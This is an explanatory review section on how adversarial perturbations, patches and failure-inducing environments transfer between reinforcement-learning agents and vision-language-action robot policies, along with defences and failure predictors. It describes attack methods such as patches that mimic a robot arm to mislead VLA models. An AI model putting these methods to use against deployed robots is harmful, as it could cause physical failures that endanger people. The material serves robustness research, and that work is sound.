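A DQN stores its past observations, actions and rewards in a memory and trains on random batches from it. To test transfer, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained a second network of similar design on the memory of a DQN learning to play Pong. They took 100 observations from that memory and perturbed each one to make the DQN choose a randomly picked action instead of the one it rated best. They used either the gradient sign step or a method that changes the most influential pixels. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected the second network.

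The second network did not gather its own experience, so this test is more like comparing two classifiers trained on the same images than comparing two agents that learned independently. It leaves out the difference that seemed most likely to weaken transfer, which is that each policy normally learns from experience it gathered itself.

The 70% also can't be compared with the results of Huang and colleagues, because it measures how often the network's choice changed, not how many points it lost. A wrong move in Pong loses no points if the ball is still far away. The network had only three actions to choose from and won 51% of its games after regular training, so its preference among them may often have been slight. Behzadan and Munir did not report how often random noise changed the network's choice.

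Perturbations may fool an agent even when they are made on a model that doesn't choose actions. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made perturbations on stand-in models with different but related objectives. One of these, called the "psychic", differed from the agent in its loss and number of outputs and had a very different decision surface, but its perturbations still fooled the agent. According to the paper, this challenges the idea that adversarial examples transfer because models have similar decision boundaries. The result fits better with the idea that both models rely on the same fragile patterns in what they observe.

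### Simulated robots and the Hopper asymmetry

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer between policies for simulated robots. Unlike the Atari attacks, this one changes the robot's actual state, such as the angle or speed of a joint, so the policy receives an accurate observation of the altered state.

Xiong and colleagues started from a safe run of the source policy, changed the state at some step by at most ε in each dimension, and let the policy continue. If the robot later broke a safety rule, for instance by dropping too low or tilting too far, they counted the changed state as adversarial. They found such states with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They then started other policies from the same states and counted how many times those policies failed.

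The table gives results for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. A2C, PPO and TRPO are the algorithms that trained the policies.

| States found against | Share on which the A2C policy fails | Share on which the PPO policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| A2C policy | 100% | 13% |
| PPO policy | 98% | 100% |
| TRPO policy | 97% | 23% |

The A2C policy fails on nearly all the altered observations that make the other policies fail, while the PPO policy handles most of those that make the others fail. This is partly because the A2C policy fails more often in general. When Xiong and colleagues nudged the robot at random, it failed 1.29% of the time with the A2C policy and 0.41% with the PPO policy. Even the 13% failure rate is about 32 times the PPO policy's rate under random nudges.

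Those base rates are too close together to explain the whole asymmetry. If both policies' failures came from the same pool of states, the shared failures would be the same states whichever policy we started from, so the two transfer rates would differ only by the ratio of the base rates, about 3.1. A rate of 13% in one direction would then imply about 41% in the other, but the measured rate is 98%.

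However, the states came from different pools. A state found against the PPO policy lies very close to that policy's path, since ε was only 0.001 for Hopper. The A2C policy may move the robot quite differently and may never have encountered such a state in training, in which case it could fall from there even without the alteration. Starting the A2C policy from unaltered states on the PPO policy's path would test this, but Xiong and colleagues report no such check.

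Some of the states may also be impossible to recover from. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can have so much forward momentum that it will fall whatever it does. The PPO policy recovered from 87% of the states found against the A2C policy, which proves that those were recoverable. There is no such proof for most of the states found against the PPO policy. If many of them are unrecoverable, the 98% is partly due to the robot's physics rather than a weakness that the policies share.

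The PPO policy rarely failed under small random changes, but when Bayesian optimisation searched for changes that would cause failure, it failed in 5.27% of trials, compared with 2.18% for the A2C policy. The PPO policy was therefore not sturdier against both kinds of change.

Transfer also varied between robots. For Ant, a four-legged robot, states found by attacking one policy defeated each of the other four policies more than 78% of the time. Transfer was generally lower for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Xiong and colleagues tested only one policy per algorithm on each robot, so a difference between two policies could come from the algorithms or from variation between training runs.

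An attacker can also influence observations by controlling something the robot sees. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker trained another agent whose behavior reduced a robot's return. All the robots came close to the maximum return in 30 runs with an agent that behaved randomly. Agents trained against one robot also reduced the returns of others, but by different amounts, which the paper takes as a sign that the robots' policies differed.

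### Sensitive directions across games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, asked whether a perturbation computed from a single observation also works on other observations, in other games and against differently trained policies. She calls a direction highly sensitive if a small shift along it greatly reduces a policy's return, while a random shift of the same length barely reduces it.

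To find one, she took a random screen from one episode and computed the smallest perturbation v that would change the policy's action. She then added the same perturbation, rescaled to a fixed length κ, to every observation s in a different episode:

s* = s + κ · v / ‖v‖₂

She measured the damage on a scale set by the policy's normal score and the score it gets by choosing the worst action every time:

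impact = (normal score − score under attack) / (normal score − worst score)

The next table gives average impacts over ten episodes. Korkmaz computed these directions with a method that favours changing fewer pixels.

| Game attacked | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
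| JamesBond | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 100% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

Adversarial directions computed in other games reduced a policy's performance far more than noise did. Korkmaz concludes that policies for different games learn related non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described in image datasets.

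The result depends heavily on the attack, though. With the Carlini–Wagner method, directions from another game had an impact of 1.7% to 3.6% in TimePilot, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, less than the impact of noise. In RoadRunner and Pong, their impact was above 90%.

The noise comparison may also be too weak a test of the first method. Gaussian noise makes small changes across the whole screen, while a perturbation of the same length that changes fewer pixels must change them more. Repeating that perturbation in every frame is somewhat like painting a mark on the screen. A random mark that changed equally few pixels by equally large amounts would have been a stricter control.

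A fixed direction can do more harm than a perturbation recomputed for each screen. In JamesBond, recomputed perturbations had an impact of only 9.8%, because they pushed the policy toward a different action each time. The fixed direction often pushed the policy toward one action, which kept the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changed choices moved to a single action, and the agent got stuck. Korkmaz argues that such a direction corresponds to a feature the policy uses to choose that action.

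She then tested policies that had undergone adversarial training. The directions came from ordinarily trained policies, so this was a transfer attack.

| Adversarially trained policy for | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 39.7% | 54.6% | 2.3% |
| Pong | 100% | 65.9% | 1.9% |
| BankHeist | 75.8% | 24.1% | 6.1% |

Adversarial training gave much less protection here than it gave image classifiers against examples made on ordinary models. Korkmaz concludes that the defended policies learn non-robust features similar to those learned by undefended ones. Another possibility is that the training covered only small changes to each pixel, and a perturbation concentrated in fewer pixels can exceed those limits. The RoadRunner policy was also harmed more by another game's direction than by its own game's, the reverse of what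 one would expect if the damage came mainly from patterns in RoadRunner.

### Patches that fool instruction-following robots

Recent work has moved to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build them on pretrained vision-language models and train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. Most therefore learn from a fixed dataset, as classifiers do, rather than by trial and error.

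The usual attack is an adversarial patch, a small visible square that the attacker pastes into the image or prints and places in view of the camera. Its area is limited, but its pixels can be any colour. One patch normally has to work throughout an episode and on many tasks.

An adversarial patch also hides part of the scene, so its effect should be compared with that of a random patch of the same size. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, made this comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks grouped into suites. An adversarial patch covering 5% of the image cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a widely tested policy, from 91% to 9% on the Long suite. A random patch cut it only to 80%. A random patch hurt the older OpenVLA more, cutting its success rate on the same suite from 54.2% to 24.2%, so a transferred patch would look damaging to that policy even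 if the patch's pattern had no effect.

Wu and colleagues used EDPA, a patch method from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025). Patches that Xu and colleagues made on one LIBERO suite worked about as well on the other three as patches made with full access. Xu and colleagues also made patches on a base model and tested them on versions that developers had trained further for particular tasks. Those patches were generally weaker but still caused many failures.

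Transfer between different VLA designs is harder. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that this is because earlier attacks searched for patches that changed the source policy's actions as much as possible, but VLA models represent actions differently. OpenVLA outputs them as discrete symbols, CronusVLA as continuous values and UniVLA in a code it learned from videos. A patch tuned to one of these formats may have little effect on a model that uses another.

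Fu and colleagues instead attacked the policies' ability to find the robot's own arm in the picture, which all of them probably need. Their method weakens the model's response to the real arm and makes the patch resemble an arm, both in its visual features and in its match to words such as "claw". The patches caused an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 target models, compared with roughly 18% to 21% for what the researchers call the strongest earlier methods.

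An ordinary picture of a robot arm also worked better than several of the more sophisticated attacks. Nobody had tuned the picture to any model, so its success cannot come from a quirk of the source policy. Like the false ball in Pong, it gives the robot misleading but meaningful information about the scene. The weakness these policies share may be closer to confusing two similar objects than to relying on a pattern people cannot see.

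Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also attacked the visual features and not the actions. They found that a linear map from the source policy's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's. If such a map held exactly apart from a limited error, a patch that moved the source's features would have to move the target's as well:

change in target's features ≥ σ × change in source's features − r

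Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map scales any change, and r is the most the unexplained part can differ between the clean and the patched image. Lu and colleagues also found correlations close to 1 along the directions where the two policies' features matched best. But σ depends on the worst-matched direction, and the formula guarantees nothing if σ is near zero. So the measurements make transfer plausible but don't show how much to expect.

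They also used the finding that slightly robust classifiers are better source models. Adversarially training a VLA model would take too much compute, so they imitated its effect by adding a small perturbation to each image to weaken the patch, then improving the patch until it worked despite the perturbation. They report that the resulting patches transferred across models, tasks and camera views, including on physical robots.

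A patch that misleads a second policy only briefly could still cause many failures if that policy recovers as poorly as the one Wu and colleagues tested. They removed their patch two seconds after it began to affect the robot. With a clear view again, the same policy completed only 36.2% of the Long tasks. When they instead added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions, it completed 89.9%, or 87.0% if the errors always pointed the same way. When the robot failed, it had usually run out of time and had not done irreversible damage.

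### A defence that transfers between tasks

If policies for different tasks share a weakness, repairing it in one might help to repair it in another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this with OpenVLA-OFT policies that specialised in different LIBERO suites. Their method has four steps:

1. Adversarially train the visual encoder, the part that processes the camera images, of a policy for the Spatial suite.
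2. Subtract the encoder's original weights from its new ones. The difference, Δ, is the defence update.
3. Do the same with a policy for the Object suite.
4. Combine the two updates and add the result to the encoder of a policy for the Goal or Long suite, leaving the rest of that policy unchanged.

The Spatial and Object updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09, so their average was shorter than a typical source update. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the average by about 1.35 to restore the length.

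The table shows success rates with EDPA patches in both of the robot's camera views. The attacker made the old patches using the undefended policy and the new ones using the defended policy.

| Defence | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Update from Spatial alone | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
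| Plain average of both updates | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training on the target's own tasks | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The rescaled update protected against the old patches nearly as well as adversarial training on the target's own tasks, and it barely affected success without an attack. On Long, the defended policy failed 53.4% of the time with new patches and 20.6% with the old ones. Patches made on an undefended policy thus transferred poorly to its defended version, as happened with image classifiers.

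Defence updates from other tasks gave a smaller gain against printed patches on a real robot arm. Across four tasks, with 100 trials of each, the average success rate was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. Updates from two other tasks raised the rate with a patch to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from adversarial training on the task itself.

The defence protected only against the kinds of attack that the source policies had learned to resist. Updates trained on EDPA patches left OpenVLA with success rates of 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long under a different attack, which disrupts the model's attention. Updates from a broader defence method raised those rates to 71.8% and 43.2%.

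### Does shared pretraining explain the transfer?

Shared pretraining probably explains part of the transfer between VLA models. The defence adds one encoder's weight changes to another, so it works only between encoders with the same design and starting weights, where corresponding weights have similar functions. Its success suggests that training for different tasks leaves much of the original encoder intact, including its weaknesses. The patches that Xu and colleagues made on a base model and used against models derived from it also support this.

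The comparisons between designs are less clear. Fu and colleagues chose OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA for their different ways of producing actions, not for differences in visual pretraining. Wu and colleagues point out that their two policies share a backbone, the large pretrained model they are built on. Transfer between such policies is weak evidence that the same altered observations would fool a robot built on an unrelated model.

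Policies can share failures even without pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained Atari policies from different random weights, and perturbations still transferred between them. Sharing an image network does not always make attacks transfer, either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models just because they shared one. However, those attacks had a harder goal than attacks on a robot, because almost any wrong movement can make a robot fail.

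To test whether patches transfer because of shared pretraining or shared robot data, one could train four policies, one for each combination of two unrelated pretrained encoders and two sets of robot demonstrations. Pretraining would be the likelier cause if patches transferred mainly between policies with the same encoder, and the robot data would be if they transferred mainly between policies with the same demonstrations. A patch that depicts a robot arm might fool all four policies, which wouldn't favor either explanation.

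## Do environments that defeat one policy defeat others?

Mazes found by searching for one agent's failures can also defeat other agents, even ones with a very different architecture. But policies trained in different environments can have different main weaknesses at the same task. Few experiments directly test one policy in another's worst environments.

### Simple mazes that defeat capable agents

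In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that have to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, which they see in first person. Agents had recently matched average human performance on these mazes. Ruderman and colleagues searched for maze layouts that made the agents do badly, and found catastrophic failures in which agents could not find the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes. These failures transferred between agents, including ones with significantly different architectures.

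*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes this work and the search methods that DeepMind, an AI company, was developing at the time. One method tries different configurations to minimise an agent's expected reward, without needing a gradient. The maze results appear to come from this method. The search found mazes with a high chance of failure, which random sampling almost never produced. The agent's chance of failure stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

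Removing walls from a maze cannot close a route, so a solvable maze stays solvable and the shortest path to the goal cannot get longer. The agent was therefore failing in mazes that should have been no harder than the originals.

General fragility probably doesn't explain the transfer either. The maze agents did well on average, unlike the classifiers that failed on almost every strange pose, so a second agent should solve most random mazes. If it fails in mazes chosen to defeat the first agent, the choice of mazes probably contributes to the failure.

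However, random mazes may be the wrong comparison for mazes with many walls removed. If open layouts were rare in training, agents may have learned to navigate by following corridors and may get lost in any open space. A second agent would then fail in most open mazes, whether or not the first agent had failed in them. An experimenter could check this by testing the second agent in random mazes with equally few walls. If it solved those but failed in the selected mazes, the two agents would share a more specific weakness than getting lost in open space.

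Ruderman and colleagues ask whether biases in the distribution of training environments cause these failures. Such a bias could explain why different architectures fail in the same mazes, much as photographers' preference for certain views could explain why different classifiers fail on the same poses.

### Weaknesses that depend on the agent

Agents that search in different ways should share fewer failures. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes a generator that learned to build 8 by 8 mazes against four kinds of agent: an optimal agent, a depth-first searcher, a right-hand wall follower, and a DQN. The mazes developed differently for each agent, and the generator could exploit each agent's weaknesses.

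An environment can defeat one kind of policy but not another. Suppose the goal is on an open floor, away from every wall, and the agent starts beside the outer wall. An agent that always follows the wall will circle the room forever. A depth-first searcher, which follows each route to its end before backing up, will eventually try every tile and reach the goal. The failure should transfer to any other agent that follows walls, however it learned to do so. One of the agents Jiang and colleagues trained learned roughly this habit, so two separately trained policies could plausibly share it.

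A policy's training environment can matter just as much. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compares five navigation policies on maps from several generators. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded in 99.5% of runs there but collided in 96.7% of runs in mazes. The policy trained in mazes succeeded in 75.1% of its maze runs.

If both policies made one run in each of the same mazes, these figures put narrow limits on the transfer rate. Between 22% and 26% of the mazes that defeated the sparse-map policy would also have defeated the maze policy, which failed 24.9% of the time overall. A failure by the sparse-map policy would therefore be almost no help in predicting whether the maze policy failed in the same maze. At least 87% of the maze policy's failures would transfer to the sparse-map policy, but only because the sparse-map policy failed in nearly every maze.

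A policy trained on a combination of maps succeeded in 76.7% of maze runs and 99.1% of sparse-map runs. One policy could learn to handle both, which suggests that the sparse-map policy failed in mazes because it had not been trained in walled environments.

Agents can also fail in the same environments for different reasons. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three vision-language models solved 6 of 150 maze episodes, and each model's failed runs typically ended in a different behaviour. Because the models failed almost every episode, a high transfer rate between them would not show that they shared a flaw.

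### Using an agent's early failures to find its later ones

Agents usually fail more often early in training than at the end. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used these early failures to look for rare failures in the finished agent. If the early and late versions fail in similar situations, the early failures show where to test the finished agent.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Driving, the agent controls a car, the environment configuration is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In Humanoid, the agent has to keep a jointed human figure standing. The configuration is the figure's starting posture, and a fall counts as a failure.

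Random testing is a slow way to find such failures. A typical Humanoid agent, after fewer than 300,000 training episodes, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. If p is the chance of failure per episode, the chance of seeing no failures in N random episodes is

(1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1/110,000 and N = 300,000, a developer who tested the agent for as long as it had trained would have about a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

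Uesato and colleagues' search works as follows:

1. During training, record each starting configuration, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. If the agent was adding randomness to its actions in order to explore, record how much.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given configuration.
3. Draw many random configurations and use the network to pick the one most likely to cause a failure.
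4. Run the finished agent from that configuration.
5. If it succeeds, draw a new set of configurations and try again.

The network needs much less computation than an episode, so it can screen out most configurations before the agent runs. Drawing a new set each time also keeps the search from repeatedly testing one configuration that the network has wrongly rated as dangerous.

The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median for five agents, with the range in brackets.

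| How the experimenter chooses configurations | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Reusing configurations that caused failures in training | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| With the failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 in Driving and 3,100 in Humanoid. Total time fell by less because the predictor also had to be trained. Finding a Humanoid failure took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

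In Humanoid, the finished agent failed in about 3% of episodes that began from the chosen postures, compared with a base rate of about 0.0009%. A 3% transfer rate would be low between image classifiers, but here it is a large increase. The agent survived most episodes from these postures, so the failures were probably not due to recovery being impossible.

Reusing the exact configurations that had caused failures in training worked much less well than using the predictor. In Humanoid, finding a failure this way took about a tenth as many episodes as random testing, but roughly 300 times as many as the predictor. For one of the five agents, none of the old configurations caused a failure, and the experimenters had to return to random testing. In Driving, fewer than 20 of the old configurations could have come from the test distribution, and none of those caused a failure.

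A type of failure can persist in an agent even if few of the exact configurations that defeated an earlier version still defeat it. The agent may have learned to handle the particular configurations it trained on, and some of the earlier failures may have come from the randomness added for exploration. The predictor can average over many such failures and pick out new configurations with similar features.

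### Why the early agent's failures can be enough

Uesato and colleagues explain the method with a simple case. Let x be a configuration and θ describe a version of the agent, and suppose the chance of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g measures how dangerous the configuration is for every version, and h measures how fragile a version is. Suppose an early version crashes on three tracks in 20%, 4% and 2% of episodes. If the finished version crashes a thousandth as often on each track, its rates are 0.02%, 0.004% and 0.002%. The order is the same, so a predictor trained on the early version still picks the most dangerous track to test. Learning that order from the early version would also take about a thousandth as many episodes as learning it from the finished one.

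The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails overall. Testing only dangerous configurations would overestimate the failure rate, so the experimenter has to correct for that selection. Suppose 1% of configurations are dangerous, and the agent fails in 1% of episodes from those and never from the others. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so random testing would need about 10,000 episodes to see one failure. Testing only the dangerous configurations would need about 100, and the experimenter would then multiply the measured failure rate by 0.01.

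Real configurations don't divide so neatly. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw them at random and keep each one with probability f(x)^α, where f is now the predicted chance of failure. They estimate the overall rate from T episodes as

p̂ = (Z / T) · Σ Cₜ / f(xₜ)^α

Cₜ is 1 if episode t ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of f(x)^α over random configurations. Dividing by f(xₜ)^α gives less weight to failures from configurations the method tests unusually often. If the predictor were exact, α = 1/2 would give the estimate with the lowest variance.

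In Driving, this method needed 750 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. In Humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The predictor also helped the experimenters choose between 50 versions of a Humanoid agent saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of the versions never failed, so the experimenters could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as robust as the one they picked using random testing.

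### When the predictor would miss failures

The method depends on early and late versions of the agent failing in related ways, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A driving agent might crash mostly on sharp bends early in training, but by the end have mastered bends and started to drive too fast on long straights. The predictor would keep choosing tracks with sharp bends, where the agent no longer crashes.

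A predictor can also miss a type of failure that was present all along. Suppose it predicts only a 0.0001 chance of failure for a configuration where the agent often fails. With α = 1/2, the method keeps that configuration 1% of the time it comes up, and counts any failure there 100 times as heavily as a failure in a configuration it always keeps. Most estimates would include no such failure and be too low, while a few would be far too high.

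This does not seem to have happened often in the two tasks. Uesato and colleagues compared their estimates with long random tests of 5 million episodes in Driving and 20 million in Humanoid. They argue that the estimates would have been erratic if the predictor had badly neglected some kinds of failure. In Humanoid, they also used a network that predicts a higher chance of failure for configurations unlike any in its training data.

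In a new task, however, an experimenter would not have such a long random test to compare with. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor, which takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. If the random tests find several failures, the experimenter uses the estimate from those tests. But if failures are too rare for random testing to find, running both does not protect against a poor predictor.

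The search covers only configurations that the task's generator can produce. A driver might crash on a kind of road that the generator never makes, and neither the predictor nor random testing would reveal it. Some failures may also depend on chance events during an episode, which the predictor cannot infer from the starting configuration. If every configuration were equally dangerous, choosing between them would find failures no faster than random testing.

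Most importantly for transfer, the early and late versions come from the same training run. The finished agent developed from the weights of the earlier ones, so we expect their weaknesses to be related. Agents that started from different weights or learned from different environments may share fewer weaknesses. An experimenter could test this by training a predictor on one agent's history and using it to search for another agent's failures.

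### Different weaknesses in the same task

In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the weaknesses of three agents with much less in common. Each had to find an object of a named type in a simulated house. The first was a policy trained with the reinforcement learning method DD-PPO in ProcTHOR, a simulator that generates houses. The second, Uni-NaVid, had trained on HM3D, another collection of indoor environments. The third was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model.

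Zhang and colleagues ran each agent in ProcTHOR houses, gave a language model 15 successful and 15 failed episodes, and asked it to propose measurable features that might explain the difference. One example is the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest route that the agent must travel before the target first comes into view. If the route is 10 metres long and the target is first visible after 7 metres, the ratio is 0.7.

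They then tested each proposed feature on all of the agent's episodes by ranking the episodes by that feature and measuring the gap in success rate between the top and bottom thirds. They kept a feature only if the gap was large enough and the feature added information that the others did not.

| Agent | Success rate in ProcTHOR | Leading weakness | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1% | Target visibility | 28.5 points |
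| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | Blind-path ratio | 37.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | Blind-path ratio | 37.6 points |

The DD-PPO policy's biggest weakness therefore differed from that of the other two. The number of rooms on the route also mattered for Uni-NaVid, with a gap of 34.8 points. But the main results include no test of any agent on the episodes that defeated another, so they do not show how much the agents' failures overlap.

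Policies with different main weaknesses may still share many failures. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of episode, and two policies fail at the invented rates below.

| Kind of episode | Policy A fails | Policy B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target easy to see, short blind path | 5% | 20% |
| Target hard to see, short blind path | 30% | 35% |
| Target easy to see, long blind path | 15% | 60% |
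| Target hard to see, long blind path | 40% | 75% |

A hard-to-see target raises A's failure rate by 25 points and B's by 15, while a long blind path raises A's by 10 and B's by 40. The policies have different main weaknesses, but A's failures still help to predict B's because both have some trouble with both conditions. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, B fails in about 56% of the episodes that defeat A, compared with 47.5% of all episodes.

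Even when two agents share the same main weakness and its effect is large, it can be a poor predictor of whether they will fail in the same episode. Suppose episodes are divided into thirds by the length of their blind paths, and two policies each fail in 69% of episodes in the longest third, 50% in the middle third and 31% in the shortest. The 38-point gap between the longest and shortest thirds is about the same as for Uni-NaVid and Gemini. If nothing else connects the two policies' failures, each fails in only about 55% of the episodes that defeat the other, compared with 50% of all episodes.

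DD-PPO trained in ProcTHOR houses and Uni-NaVid did not, so the difference in their weaknesses may reflect their training data as much as their designs. It may also reflect their different evaluation sets, which had 1,550 ProcTHOR episodes for DD-PPO and 655 for Uni-NaVid.

Zhang and colleagues generated new training environments for each agent based on its leading weakness. After one round, DD-PPO's success rate rose to 85.4%, compared with 82.4% after the same amount of training on environments where it often failed, chosen without regard to the weakness. Uni-NaVid reached 54.5%, compared with 53.1% for the equivalent failure-based training. Gemini's weights were not available, so they gave it a worked example from a successful run instead. Its success rate rose to 43.7%, compared with 41.8% when the example came from an episode it had failed.

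These gains suggest that the diagnosed weaknesses were real. But an environment with a long blind path might also have helped DD-PPO, so the environments may not have needed to match the agent. Swapping the environments between agents would test this.

Weaknesses can also change as an agent learns. After the first round, Gemini's main weakness became the remoteness of the target's room, while the other two agents kept their original weaknesses. A list of environments that defeat one version of an agent may therefore go out of date, as the old Humanoid postures did.

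### Warning signs that carry over between policies

Two policies may also show similar signs before they fail. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a robot's planned movements to estimate the chance that the current run will fail. It does not use camera images or the policy's internal workings.

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the next plan covers the remaining 8 again. ActProbe measures the average squared difference between the two plans over those shared steps, as well as the overall size of the planned movements. A robot that keeps changing its plan or makes unusually large corrections is more likely to be failing. A small network combines these measurements over time with the written task description and the time elapsed.

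Huang and colleagues score the detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every failed run scores higher than every successful one.

For example, suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, the failed run scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

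ActProbe had an AUC of 71.4% for the policy π₀ and 73.8% for OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks absent from its training, using only the first quarter of each run. In both cases, it was trained on runs of the policy it monitored. Huang and colleagues also report that it can transfer to other policies without further training.

A failure detector could transfer between two policies that fail in different environments. One robot might hesitate and then fail when a cup is partly hidden, and another when a drawer is stiff. A detector that recognises hesitation could have an AUC of 100% for both, even if they never fail at the same task. Two robots could also fail at the same tasks while only one of them hesitates first, and a detector trained on that robot would miss the other's failures.

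The failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues used receives the environment configuration before the run starts, so if it also worked for a second policy, that would be evidence that similar configurations tend to make both policies fail. ActProbe receives the movements that a policy plans during the run, so its success shows mainly that different policies behave similarly when they are likely to fail.

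AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUC on a second policy may still need a new alarm threshold before it can be used. Suppose the second policy normally makes larger movements than the first. Its failed runs might score higher than its successful ones, giving a high AUC, while nearly all its runs exceed the threshold set for the first policy.

Shared failures could still contribute to ActProbe's AUC on a second policy, because ActProbe also receives the task description. If a task was hard for both policies and ActProbe had learned that runs of it often fail, it could predict some of the second policy's failures from the description alone. An experimenter could exclude this effect by calculating the AUC within each task, where every run has the same description.
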